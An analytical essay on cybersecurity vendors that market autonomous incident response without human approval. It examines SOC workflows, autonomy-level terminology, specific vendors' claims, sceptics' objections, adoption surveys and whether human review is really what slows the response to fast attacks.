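# Removing humans from the loop as a selling point in security products

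## What happens between an alert and a response

Some cybersecurity companies advertise that their software detects attacks and acts against them without a person's approval. The action can be minor, such as blocking one internet address, or severe, such as locking an employee out of every system at work. Sellers present the lack of human approval as an advantage, mainly because software responds in seconds and at any hour. Sceptics reply that software makes mistakes just as quickly, and that a mistaken response can stop a business much as an attack would. They disagree about particular steps in a process that few outsiders see.

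A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work starts with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts take a first look at each alert, tier 2 analysts investigate the ones that look real, and tier 3 specialists do forensic work and hunt for intruders whom no alert has revealed. Many organisations do not employ such people and instead pay for a managed detection service, an outside company whose analysts watch many customers' systems.

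SOCs have accumulated tools over the years. They began with log collection, according to *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025). The software for this, called SIEM, gathers records of activity from across the organisation and searches them for suspicious patterns. Endpoint detection came later. It runs on individual laptops and servers, where it monitors programs and can disconnect the machine from the network. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) runs scripted responses across several tools. The newest tools are AI agents, programs built around a language model that choose each step based on the result of the last.

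### A stolen password at night

Suppose an attacker has a payroll clerk's password. At 3:10 a.m., the attacker signs in to the clerk's email from a country where the company has no office, sets up a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address, and opens a shared folder of bank details.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST's guide to handling such cases, counts every login attempt, including the clerk's genuine ones, as an "event", meaning something observable that happened on a computer system. Large companies' log systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports cited by Ndichu and colleagues, so no person could pick out the odd login by eye. Software already does the detection, and hardly anyone objects. A rule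 compares the login with the clerk's usual hours and places, and raises an alert. People wrote that rule beforehand and decided how unusual a login has to be to trigger it.

The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. A tier 1 analyst opens the alert, checks whether the clerk is travelling, and ranks the case. Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by the importance of the system and the stage the attacker has reached, rather than by order of arrival. Most alerts come to nothing. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues includes a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The figure will differ at other sites, but the imbalance explains why so many products start with triage. Software can suppress alerts that resemble earlier false positives (harmless activity that a tool treats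 as an attack) and rank the rest. It can also join related alerts, so that the login, the forwarding rule and the opened folder reach the analyst as one incident instead of three.

If the alert is not dismissed, somebody has to establish what the intruder did, in what order, and whether the same intruder is using other accounts. A superficial search may leave the attacker active on machines that nobody examined. Much of the work is fetching and comparing records. An AI agent that finds the forwarding rule might search every other mailbox for the same outside address, even though nobody scripted that search. Other evidence is not in the logs. For example, a phone call to the clerk would settle whether the login came from a thief or from the clerk in a hotel room on a family holiday.

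Containment is any action that limits the attack. Here it means disabling the account and ending the open session, and perhaps taking the clerk's laptop off the network. An analyst can do this with a few clicks, or a script can do it automatically. The effect on the clerk is the same either way, even if the login was genuine. Nelson and colleagues mention that some teams delay containment to gather evidence, diverting the attacker into a monitored decoy system, but they warn that the delay is dangerous. They firmly recommend that staff be able to choose and perform containment by hand, but say only that organisations should *consider* configuring their tools to perform some containment automatically.

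Remediation removes the attacker and repairs the damage. A person or a program deletes the forwarding rule, resets the password and reopens the account. Finding out how the password leaked takes longer, and the company's lawyers decide whether it must notify the people whose bank details were in the folder.

These steps can happen in a different order. Microsoft says that automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender products, disables a compromised account while the attack is still in progress and leaves the investigation and repairs to the customer's staff. Containment then happens before anyone has looked at the case. Most of the argument about removing people concerns containment because it is the first step in the sequence that changes anything outside the SOC.

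### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in this process are older than the products. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds "human in the loop" in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems by whether they had one. Military writers later added a middle term, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined all three for robotic weapons. Its definitions apply to security with little change. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts within preset limits while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and people learn of it afterwards or not at all.

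In the first arrangement, the clerk's account stays open until an analyst approves the lockout. In the second, the software disables the account at 3:11 a.m., and a night-shift analyst sees this and can reverse it. In the third, the software disables the account with no analyst watching, and the clerk finds out at breakfast.

The middle term, "on the loop," can be misleading because the person may have little control. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a person on the loop as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited. Its report quotes the military writer Peter W. Singer on an anti-rocket gun whose operator has half a second to overrule it. A lone analyst watching hundreds of automatic lockouts scroll past would have similarly little chance to intervene.

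DiNapoli's deeper objection is that a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance, which the driver merely watches. Similarly, in the stolen password example, a seller could say that a human is in the loop because an analyst closes the case the next morning, although nobody approved the lockout. DiNapoli wants the US Defense Department to stop using the terms altogether. For security products, it seems enough to draw the loop around a single action, such as disabling one account, and find out whether a person approves it.

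### Automated and autonomous

Sellers also use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a roboticist's complaint about this habit, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) defines an automated system as one that carries out steps someone wrote in advance, and an autonomous system as one that chooses its own steps in situations nobody scripted. The robotics professor Noel Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, distinguished them by surroundings. An automatic robot repeats its sequence in a structured setting, like an arm painting cars, while an autonomous robot copes with an open one. Mayoral-Vilches rejects that test because automation can handle complicated surroundings too, and uses adaptation as the test instead. His version suits security better because every company network is untidy, yet scripts run on all of them.

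A script that disables any account with a login from a new country after midnight is automated. An agent that weighs the login against the forwarding rule and then chooses between a lockout and a forced password change is closer to autonomous. These terms don't specify how much human oversight a system has. The script may run for years with nobody reviewing it, and the agent may need permission for each action. Mayoral-Vilches gives the example of XBOW, an AI system that searches software for exploitable flaws. Its maker advertised it as fully autonomous and needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed the findings before submitting them.

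### Five levels of autonomy

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) distinguishes five levels of automation between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to software. They derive from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), in which automation applies separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Ghanem's levels cover only deciding and acting. This restriction matters because a SOC can leave the collecting and sorting of evidence entirely to software and still have a person make every decision.

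| Level | Who does what | The stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts; software may supply information | An analyst reads the log and disables the account |
| L1, advisory | Software proposes; a person decides and acts | The alert recommends a lockout; the analyst weighs this and disables the account |
| L2, approved autonomy (in the loop) | Software prepares the action and carries it out once a person approves | The analyst approves and the software disables the account |
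| L3, bounded autonomy (on the loop) | Software acts within limits that a person set beforehand; a person can stop it and later checks a sample | The software disables the account at once, because the limits cover ordinary staff accounts; the analyst on shift can reverse it |
| L4, full autonomy (out of the loop) | Software acts; people learn afterwards or not at all | The software disables the account; the company hears of it from a report or from the clerk |

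At L2, Ghanem requires the approver to see the evidence and reach a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, so a pop-up with an "approve" button would not qualify. At L3, an accountable person defines in advance an "action envelope", the class of actions that the software may take at speed. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate.

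Ghanem limits how high an action may go on the scale according to five properties: how much harm a wrong action does, how easily someone can undo it, whether there is time for a review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can shape the inputs. Ranking alerts may go to L4, since it affects only the queue. Blocking a source may go to L3 if the block expires automatically. Isolating a production machine may go to L3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise only to L2. Only people may change the envelope itself. Ghanem's list does not cover disabling a user account, but that is similar to isolating a machine. By the same reasoning, disabling an ordinary clerk's account could go to L3 if someone has tested restoring it, while disabling the account of an administrator who keeps a hospital running would need more caution.

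This conceptual scheme is useful as a vocabulary, but it has no experiment of its own behind it. Mohsin and colleagues also use five levels, but they apply "human-in-the-loop" to roles across the scale, not only where a person approves each action. Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, uses three grades: assisted, augmented and fully autonomous. Level 4 on Mayoral-Vilches's six-level scale still includes human oversight, whereas Ghanem's L4 has none at the time of the action, so a level number in a brochure means little unless the seller names the scale.

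### Four meanings of "removing the human"

Ghanem's top level covers both the company that reads a full account of the lockout the next morning and the company that never hears of it, though these are very different products to own. The phrase "no human in the loop" is also too broad, because it can mean that the seller has removed any of four things: approval before the action, supervision during it, review after it, or the staff themselves.

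Approval is the easiest step to remove, and it is often only a setting. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes one product that lets buyers choose between full automation, which the company recommends, and semi-automation, under which some actions wait for a person. Defender for Business, the edition for smaller firms, is fully automated and doesn't offer that choice. In January 2021, *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced a new default under which customers who had opted into public previews would go from approving every remediation to approving none, unless they changed the setting back.

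A security product can act without human approval and still involve people in other ways. Microsoft says its attack disruption feature acts without prior approval, but that its own experts continuously review what the feature does, staff are on call around the clock for anomalous behaviour, and the customer can undo every action. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the customer's team can re-enable a disabled account from a list of past actions once the investigation is over. These are a seller's statements about its own product, and they do not establish how good the reviews are.

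An analyst may authorise a lockout of forty accounts and go home before the software has finished, leaving the action approved but unsupervised. A lack of review is harder to notice, and it matters most when nobody complains about the action. A clerk who is wrongly locked out will ring the help desk, so the mistake comes to light even if no analyst checks. But if the software wrongly dismisses an alert as harmless, the company might not learn of the error until money has gone missing.

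A firm with no security team may buy a service and truthfully say that it has no analysts, even though the provider employs many. Nelson and colleagues advise customers to specify in the contract which operational decisions the provider may make alone, such as immediately shutting off a service to contain an incident. The claim that a product works without analysts at the buyer, the seller or any provider in between is much larger than the claim that it skips an approval.

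| What is missing | What that means for the stolen password | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The software disables the account without waiting for anyone | An analyst watching at the time; a check next morning |
| Supervision during the action | Nobody is watching who could halt a run of further lockouts | Approval given earlier; a check next morning |
| Review after the action | Nobody examines whether the lockout, or the dismissed alert, was right | Approval or supervision at the time |
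| Staff | The company employs no analysts for any of these tasks | Analysts at a managed service or at the seller |

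## What sellers claim and what their products do

Sevii, a US company with fewer than 50 employees, advertises the absence of humans more bluntly than most. Its Autonomous Defense & Remediation platform won an industry award in 2026, and the winner's profile, The Hacker News' *Sevii · Autonomous Defense and Remediation (ADR) Platform* (2026), lists "No Human In the Loop Required" among the product's distinguishing features. The claim dates from the product's launch in July 2025, when TechIntelPro's *Sevii launches first AI-powered autonomous defense platform* described software that stops threats "without human intervention". In a press release of 17 February, Sevii (2026) called the platform "Level 5" and quoted its chief executive, Curt Aubley, on stopping identity theft "without humans in the loop". Sevii has since raised this to "Level 6", with "humans optional", in its listing on Amazon's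 software marketplace, *Autonomous Defense & Remediation (ADR) Platform*.

In SecurityWeek's *Sevii Targets AI-Speed Attacks With Preemptive Autonomous Defense*, Aubley explained how the software handles a compromised laptop. Detection tools that the customer already owns raise an alert. Sevii's AI agents, which the company calls Cyber Warriors, search the customer's records to confirm the alert is real. They then cut the laptop off the network, disable the employee's account, end its open sessions and force a new password. After that they connect to the laptop, delete whatever the attacker left running, put the machine back on the network and watch it for a while. According to SecurityWeek, the process typically takes two to fifteen minutes.

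An automated lockout could end the case by 3:30 a.m. if a thief used the payroll clerk's login at 3:10. But if the clerk was logging in from a hotel, only the search that is supposed to confirm the alert can prevent a mistaken lockout, because nobody reviews the result first.

### The option to keep a person

Sevii also offers an approval step through its Guards Matrix, which customers use to set which actions the agents may take alone and which need a person's sign-off. The Hacker News profile calls this "human-on-the-loop", while *Sevii Solutions for Every Organization*, a page by the government reseller Carahsoft, calls it "human-in-the-loop". Carahsoft's term matches the usual definitions, since a person who must approve an action beforehand is in the loop.

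In *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, an SC Media column under his name, Aubley recommends letting software repair low-risk machines by itself and having staff approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value ones. Near the end, he calls for responses "without a human in the loop". In another column, *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), he urges defenders to take AI "off the leash" but keeps it within the platform's governance rules.

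These statements are more compatible than they look. A product that can act without approval does not require a human, even if every customer turns on approval for every action. Read literally, Sevii's slogan describes a setting without specifying how customers use it. It does not imply that the product always acts alone or that buyers need no staff.

SecurityWeek dismisses the approval option as a "marketing comforter" that companies like to have even though waiting for a person defeats the purpose of a fast defence. That may be fair for a laptop, but on a server that handles a hospital's prescriptions, the product might be acceptable only with this option, because a mistaken shutdown could do as much harm as the attack.

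### Larger sellers

SentinelOne sells something it calls the Autonomous SOC. SentinelOne's *Autonomous SOC* defines the term as detection, investigation and response with one vendor's tools instead of a patchwork of separate products. A security operations centre with a hundred analysts could meet that definition, although the name suggests one that runs itself. The software carries out responses within policies that the customer has approved, and the company tells buyers that "your analysts own the consequential calls". In another post, *Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination*, the company said that a SOC without people was many years away at best.

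Torq, which sells automation for SOCs, is harsher about people, writing in *AI SOC, Explained* that in tools that only advise, "the human remains the bottleneck". The company says its agents can fully resolve more than 90% of cases alone, and it keeps people as the final decision-makers on high-stakes threats. The percentage doesn't show that the agents can make difficult decisions. Most alerts concern nothing harmful, as the 0.01% measurement that Ndichu and colleagues cite suggests, so software could resolve nine cases in ten without making any, and the cases that could shut down a business may all be in the remaining tenth.

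Darktrace is a British company whose software looks for unusual behaviour on networks. In a May 2026 blog post, *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, it argues that "removing the human from the loop can buy back valuable time." The company says that waiting for confirmation delays the response, tires analysts and leaves gaps when the team is busy or asleep. But it also says that analysts will always need to review alerts, make judgement calls and set limits for the AI.

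Splunk sells software that collects and searches logs. In *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, a post on the company's blog, Mitra says that the autonomous SOC is real, then describes the goal as a "Trusted Autonomous SOC" with human oversight. Mitra cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 56% of organisations believed they could have a fully autonomous SOC within three years, while 84% described their current approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented.

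Elastic, another log-search company, goes furthest in the other direction by advertising human approval as the selling point. Elastic's *What is an agentic security operations platform?* states that the product is "not a fully autonomous SOC". Agents investigate and prepare a response, and an analyst approves every action before it runs. Elastic describes the analyst as "on the loop", but by the usual definitions the analyst is in the loop. The page also promises containment "at machine speed", faster than a human queue could manage. Both promises can't hold for the same action, because a lockout that needs approval has to wait for an analyst.

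Sevii, SentinelOne and Torq all offer software that takes some actions on its own and leaves others to people, though their slogans exaggerate the differences between the products. Elastic's rule is stricter. A buyer comparing them would learn more from the list of actions that run without approval on the first day, and from who can change that list, than from the word "autonomous".

### What the levels mean

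Level numbers sound like test results, but neither Sevii's award profile nor its marketplace listing names the scale behind "Level 5" or "Level 6". None of the obvious candidates goes above 5. The car industry's levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5. Shuja (2026) uses the same range in *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto*, a proposal from the security vendor SIRP, and complains that the industry has no widely adopted, neutral scale. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* stops at L4, where people only audit the work afterwards.

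Mayoral-Vilches also adapted the driving levels. Level 0 means working with no tools, which he considers practically impossible. At Level 1 a person makes every decision with the help of tools, and at Level 2 an AI suggests plans for a person to carry out. Level 3 systems run whole sequences but need people for unusual cases. Level 4 systems aim to do the entire job with minimal intervention and some oversight. Level 5 software would handle every security task in all conditions without human intervention. In June 2025 he wrote that no such system existed and that one might never exist.

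That statement predates the models of 2026, so it doesn't establish what Sevii's product does now. The definition is more useful, because Level 5 on this scale requires a system to perform every task in all conditions. Sevii's platform relies on other companies' tools to raise most of its alerts and hands critical machines to the customer's staff, so it would fall short of Level 5 however good its agents are.

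Mayoral-Vilches sets a very strict standard, though. He counts a human as in the loop if a person could veto an action at any point, or even if someone reviews it later. Under the definitions in the previous section, a human can be out of the loop and still review the action the next morning. Someone could reject his Level 5 as unrealistic and still want Sevii to say which scale it is using.

He also has a commercial interest. He works for Alias Robotics and helps build CAI, an open-source security tool that competes with some of the systems he criticises. CAI is the only example he gives at Level 4, but he calls it semi-autonomous and says it still needs human insight in complicated situations.

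His main example against sellers' wording is XBOW, a flaw-finding system that its maker called "fully autonomous" while staff reviewed its work. XBOW had produced 1,060 findings for HackerOne, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. Automatic checks tried to confirm each finding before a person saw it. For example, if the AI flagged a web page that might run an attacker's code, a program opened the page in a browser to see whether the code ran. Sometimes a second language model checked the first one's answer.

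Mayoral-Vilches treats the staff review as proof that even an "autonomous" bug hunter needed a human safeguard. But XBOW said that HackerOne's policy on automated tools called for the review, so people might have been there to satisfy a rule and not because the AI was unreliable. Counting how many findings they rejected would show which explanation is right. The advertising is misleading either way, because a customer who read that the system "requires no human input" would reasonably assume that nobody had checked the results that made it famous.

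### Why the claim sells

Part of the appeal is that security teams are exhausted. Rod Trent, who writes about Microsoft's security tools, says in *Don't Anoint the Agents* (2026) that for anyone who has worked in a SOC the pitch "is not hype. It is relief." Alerts arrive faster than people can read them, including at night. Torq claims that 40% of alerts get no attention and that the world is short of more than four million security workers. Sellers have an interest in such figures, but the problem is familiar enough that Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* calls the idea of a SOC without people extremely compelling before discussing the obstacles.

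Sellers also promote speed. They often quote the breakout time, the time from an attacker's first access to the first move to another machine, and say that no analyst can match it. This argument makes removing people sound technically necessary, with the savings on wages as an added benefit.

Aubley is sometimes open about those savings. Security Boulevard's *Sevii Adds Ability to Dynamically Deploy AI Agents to Combat Cyberattacks* (2026) reports his view that the product will reduce the size of the team a company needs, and that there aren't enough professionals to hire anyway. In his SC Media column, he makes the softer claim that leaders will shift their employees' workloads "rather than eliminate them". The first version might appeal more to a finance director, and the second to a security analyst.

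Removing people also allows a different kind of pricing. Companies that use AI agents often pay by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word, so a heavy attack can leave them with a large bill. SecurityWeek's *Sevii Launches Cyber Swarm Defense to Make Agentic AI Security Costs Predictable* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a prepaid budget runs out halfway through an attack and the defence stops. In April 2026, Sevii began offering a fixed annual price per protected asset, regardless of the number of attacks. Aubley gave the example of "say, $50 a year" for a laptop.

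A flat price shifts the risk of a month with many attacks from the customer to the seller. It would be hard to offer if each attack also took hours of the seller's analysts' time, but extra computing is comparatively cheap. One drawback for buyers is that a seller with fixed income profits more when each investigation is shorter.

The price is not entirely clear. Sevii's marketplace listing gives a price of $3,000 for twelve months of the module that protects endpoints (laptops and servers). According to an AI-generated summary on the page, this covers one endpoint, which would make the price sixty times Aubley's figure. The summary may have the unit wrong, or the list price may only be a starting point for negotiation. Either way, a buyer would need a quotation before treating the cost as predictable.

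Sevii's main rivals for this money are managed detection services, which Aubley's column describes as labour-heavy and pre-AI. They are a tempting target because, in a survey that Darktrace published in 2026, 85% of security professionals preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. A seller who can promise similar results without the analysts can undercut these services. Yet Sevii (2026), in a press release of 4 August, lists "Managed ADR" among its own modules, so the company apparently sees some demand for a service that someone else runs for the customer.

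Investors are also an audience for these claims. Mayoral-Vilches lists recent funding rounds of $75 million for XBOW and $100 million for Horizon3.ai, another company that automates attacks to test customers' defences, and worries that this much money encourages overpromising. SecurityWeek has since reported that XBOW raised $120 million at a valuation of over $1 billion. Sevii is at a much earlier stage; CIO Influence's *Sevii Raises Pre-seed Round to Launch Autonomous Defense and Remediation (Adr) Platform* lists three venture firms behind its first round. Investors plausibly like the implication of "no human in the loop" that a company can add customers without adding staff, though these funding rounds don't prove that they pay for the phrase.

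Finally, the claim is difficult to check. A demonstration can show the software disabling an account without anyone clicking a button, but not how often it would disable the wrong account over a year in the buyer's own company. Sevii's published results don't help much here because they measure speed and cost. The company reports improvements of more than 95% in the average time to detect, investigate and fix problems at early customers, and says that its platform has saved customers over $42 million and 126,000 hours of work. Those totals come to about $333 per hour, far more than an analyst's wage, so much of the savings must have come from something other than analysts' time. A buyer deciding whether to drop the approval step would also want to know the precision of the product's actions, meaning the share of them that concerned real attacks.

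Exaggeration can bring legal action, but a vague claim such as "Level 6" is hard to prove false as long as nobody has defined the term.

### The sceptics' reasons, and how they have aged

The best-known objection comes from the research firm Gartner, which published its *Predict 2025* under the heading "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". Gartner said humans "will always contribute critical skills" and advised security leaders to use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them completely. Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, calls people who expect a SOC staffed only by machines delusional in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with 'Humanless SOC' Idiots*, which he labels a rant.

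These critics object to a SOC with no people in it, which most of the sellers above don't claim to offer. Gartner could be right that a SOC will always need people even if Sevii is right that nobody needs to approve locking a clerk's account. Some of the critics' reasons also apply to Sevii's smaller claim, so they are worth testing separately.

Chuvakin (2021), in *Stop Trying to Take Humans Out of SOC… Except… Wait… Wait… Wait…*, argued that defenders need people because attackers are people, with their own creativity and irrationality. Forrester's *The "Autonomous SOC" Is A Pipe Dream* reached the same conclusion, stating that technology "is simply not capable of human ingenuity". It argued that machine learning does well at chess because the rules are fixed, whereas attackers like to break rules, including the ones that defensive software depends on.

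This reason is weaker now. The models of 2026 find and exploit software flaws that nobody described to them, and SecurityWeek names one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as typical of the systems that make more attacks possible. If AI can be inventive in attack, a flat claim that it can't be inventive in defence is no longer credible. Chuvakin wrote in 2021 that the difference between chess and security held "today", but admitted to a growing doubt about the future.

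A narrower version of Forrester's argument still holds. Even an ingenious defensive agent may have access to only some of the evidence, and it acts only within the permissions someone gave it. A company could reduce this problem by connecting more systems or letting the agent telephone people, but this would give the software more access and more ways to do damage.

The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* also objects that complete automation would need perfect accuracy, and that by the time a team has automated one task, ten new problems will have appeared. The objection about new problems is stronger against scripts than against agents, which can attempt problems nobody prepared them for. Perfect accuracy is too high a standard, since companies employ human analysts who also make mistakes. A better test is how often people and automated systems make mistakes,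 how much harm those mistakes do and how quickly someone can undo them. A 2% error rate might be fine for blocking internet addresses for an hour and unacceptable for shutting down production servers.

Of the objections to full autonomy, the need for human oversight has held up best, because it never depended on the software being weak. A summary of Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025) lists it alongside new threats as one of two reasons why full autonomy is impossible. Somebody has to decide which systems matter most, how much disruption the business will accept and who answers for a wrong decision. A better model might advise on all of this, but it can't take responsibility for the company. Sevii's own product still depends on human decisions, since the customer fills in the Guards Matrix.

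But this kind of oversight doesn't require a person to approve each action. An analyst can set limits in the afternoon and read a report the next morning. Gartner's argument is therefore strong against dismissing a whole security team, but much weaker against letting software lock ordinary accounts overnight.

### What buyers allow

Two surveys give seemingly conflicting figures for the share of organisations that have given up the approval step. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) puts it at 14%. A survey by Kai, a company that sells software for finding and fixing security weaknesses, puts it at 32%, as reported in Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026). The surveys differ in too many ways besides their dates to show that the gap reflects rapid growth in the months between them.

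| | Darktrace | Kai |
|---|---|---|
| When | October to November 2025 | 15 to 29 June 2026 |
| Who answered | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries | 500 heads of security in four markets |
| Size of organisation | 500 employees or more | Annual revenue of at least $500 million |
| Subject | The AI's freedom to act in the SOC | Finding and fixing weaknesses in systems |
| Result | 14% let AI act independently, including some remediation | 32% allow automated remediation without human approval |

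The most important difference is probably what each company asked about. Kai asked about vulnerability management, which means finding and repairing flaws in a company's own systems, often before any attacker has used those flaws. "Remediation" there might mean installing a software update. A bad update can break a machine, but the company can test it first and install it at a quiet hour. Darktrace asked about the SOC, where remediation happens during or after an attack and may involve locking somebody out.

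The word "automated" also covers more than AI. A script that installs approved updates every Tuesday could count in Kai's survey, whereas Darktrace asked specifically about AI that acts independently. The role of approval in Kai's 32% figure is also uncertain. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* (2026) gives the same 32% for companies that permit automated remediation, without mentioning approval. It adds that more than 60% of respondents still need human intervention for automated actions and for checking repairs.

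The respondents' jobs also affect the comparison. Kai surveyed only heads of security, so its 32% is best compared with the 18% among heads of security in Darktrace's sample. Darktrace's figure was 15% for IT managers and 9% for both security architects and threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their own systems are. That would make Kai's figure too high as well, although the executives and other respondents in Darktrace's survey may work at different companies. The difference in subject between the two surveys could account for much of the remaining gap.

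Both questions set a low threshold. A company that lets AI quarantine one type of suspicious email, and do nothing else, could truthfully place itself in Darktrace's top group, because the answer required only "some" remediation actions. Even so, 70% of Darktrace's respondents said that their AI acts with human approval, and 13% said that it only makes recommendations. Darktrace sells AI that acts without approval, but its own survey found that approval was still the norm in late 2025.

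Distrust seems to hold back more buyers than money does. In Kai's survey, 52% named a lack of trust in automated decisions as the biggest barrier to more automation, while 21% named budget. The same share, 52%, said that being able to audit and explain the software's decisions would make them more confident in letting it carry out repairs. Darktrace found that 74% of respondents were limiting what AI could do in their SOC until its decisions became easier to explain.

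Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), a smaller survey by another vendor, found similar hesitation about fully automating even first-line work. Of 100 security leaders, 84% agreed that AI agents should be doing the tier 1 analyst's job, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully.

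## The argument from speed

Speed is the main reason sellers give for dropping the approval step. A thief who has the payroll clerk's password at 3:10 a.m. won't wait while an analyst finishes another case, and software can lock the account within a minute. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Attacks now do their damage in minutes or seconds.
2. A human review takes longer than that.
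3. Software can act in time.
4. Acting in time prevents the harm.
5. The human decision is what causes the delay.

A company that accepts all five for some kind of attack has good reason to let software act alone against it, provided that the software's wrong actions don't do more harm than the attacks it prevents would. There is plenty of evidence that some attacks are very fast, but much less that waiting for a person's decision is what slows the response.

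### How fast attacks are

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell defences. CrowdStrike (2026), whose software protects laptops and servers, measures breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to move from the first machine to a second. Defenders care about this move because one infected machine is much easier to contain than twenty. In the February press release for its annual threat report, the company put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It described the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

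CrowdStrike bases its report on the work of its own threat hunters and analysts, who track more than 280 named groups, so the average covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike saw. The average presumably excludes attackers stopped on the first machine, since they never break out. The company credits AI with the acceleration, but it also says that intruders now move through trusted accounts and blend into normal activity. An intruder who signs in with a working password would be quicker than one who has to force a way in, with or without AI.

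An average is also a poor guide to the typical attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine intruders break out after 12 minutes and one after 182. The average is 29 minutes, but a defender who always responds in 25 would be in time for only one of the ten. A few very quick intrusions can also pull down the average of many slow ones. The 27-second breakout is a single case, the fastest CrowdStrike has ever observed, and is too unusual to base a company's whole response plan on.

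Both numbers help sell security products, since an average of 29 minutes suggests that a better product could beat the attacker and a record of 27 seconds makes it seem that people can't keep up. Adam Meyers, head of counter-adversary operations at CrowdStrike, which sells automated protection, concludes in the same release that "security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win". This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the share of intrusions that break out within five or ten minutes would be more useful to a buyer than either of them.

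Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case that seems even more dramatic. According to Unit 42, the investigations team of Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, a criminal used AI agents to do in under ten hours what would normally take human operators around two weeks. The two weeks are an estimate of what several teams of professional testers would have needed, so the comparison is rough. The agents were about eight times faster if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, and more than thirty times faster if it means working around the clock. Part of the account comes from the attacker, who talked about the AI tools during the ransom negotiations.

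Ten hours is short for an intrusion, but it leaves plenty of time for someone to approve a lockout, if anyone notices the intruder. On the attacker's side, agents carried out the steps, but a human still set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Keeping a person in that role evidently does not prevent an operation from running very fast.

*Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*, from Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, draws a different lesson from such attacks. It argues that if an attacker uses agents for 90% of an attack, defenders must use them for 90% of their triage, investigation, remediation and threat hunting. But the share of the attacker's work done by software does not affect which of the defender's steps is slow. If people kept the remaining 10%, it could easily include approving every lockout.

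Unit 42's broader statistics are less extreme. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports that the team reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025 and found that the time attackers needed to get data out had fallen to 72 minutes, from 285 the year before. The 72-minute figure could be an average, a median or the time taken by the fastest group of attackers, which would mean very different things to a defender. It is also a closer measure of harm than breakout time, since victims usually care most about stolen data.

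### Where the time goes

Whether human review takes longer than the attack depends on what counts as the review. In an invented example, detection takes 4 minutes from the attacker's first access. The alert then waits 20 minutes for a free analyst, the analyst takes 5 minutes to decide, and the software takes 1 minute to disable the account.

| Arrangement | Detection | Queue | Decision | Action | Total |
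|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 4 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Without the decision | 4 | 20 | – | 1 | 25 |
| Without the queue | 4 | – | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Without either | 4 | – | – | 1 | 5 |

The original process takes 30 minutes, one minute longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout. Removing the decision cuts the total to 25 minutes, and removing only the queue cuts it to 10, so either change is enough to beat the average. Removing both would still not beat the 27-second breakout, because detection alone takes four minutes.

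A seller can fairly object that the queue exists only because a person has to review the alert. A product that needs no reviewer removes both the wait and the review, which cuts the total to five minutes. But waiting accounts for 20 of the 25 minutes saved, and a company can shorten the wait without giving up human approval. It can hire more analysts, rank the alerts so that severe ones come first, or let software dismiss obvious false alarms.

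Small changes of this kind can have a large effect. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one analyst and alerts arriving at random, the average wait is *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*), where *s* is the average time per alert and *u* is the share of the analyst's time that is busy. If the analyst spends five minutes on each alert and is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 5 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 20 minutes, as in the example. If software filters out half of the alerts, the analyst is busy 40% of the time, the wait falls to just over three minutes, and the whole response takes about 13 minutes.

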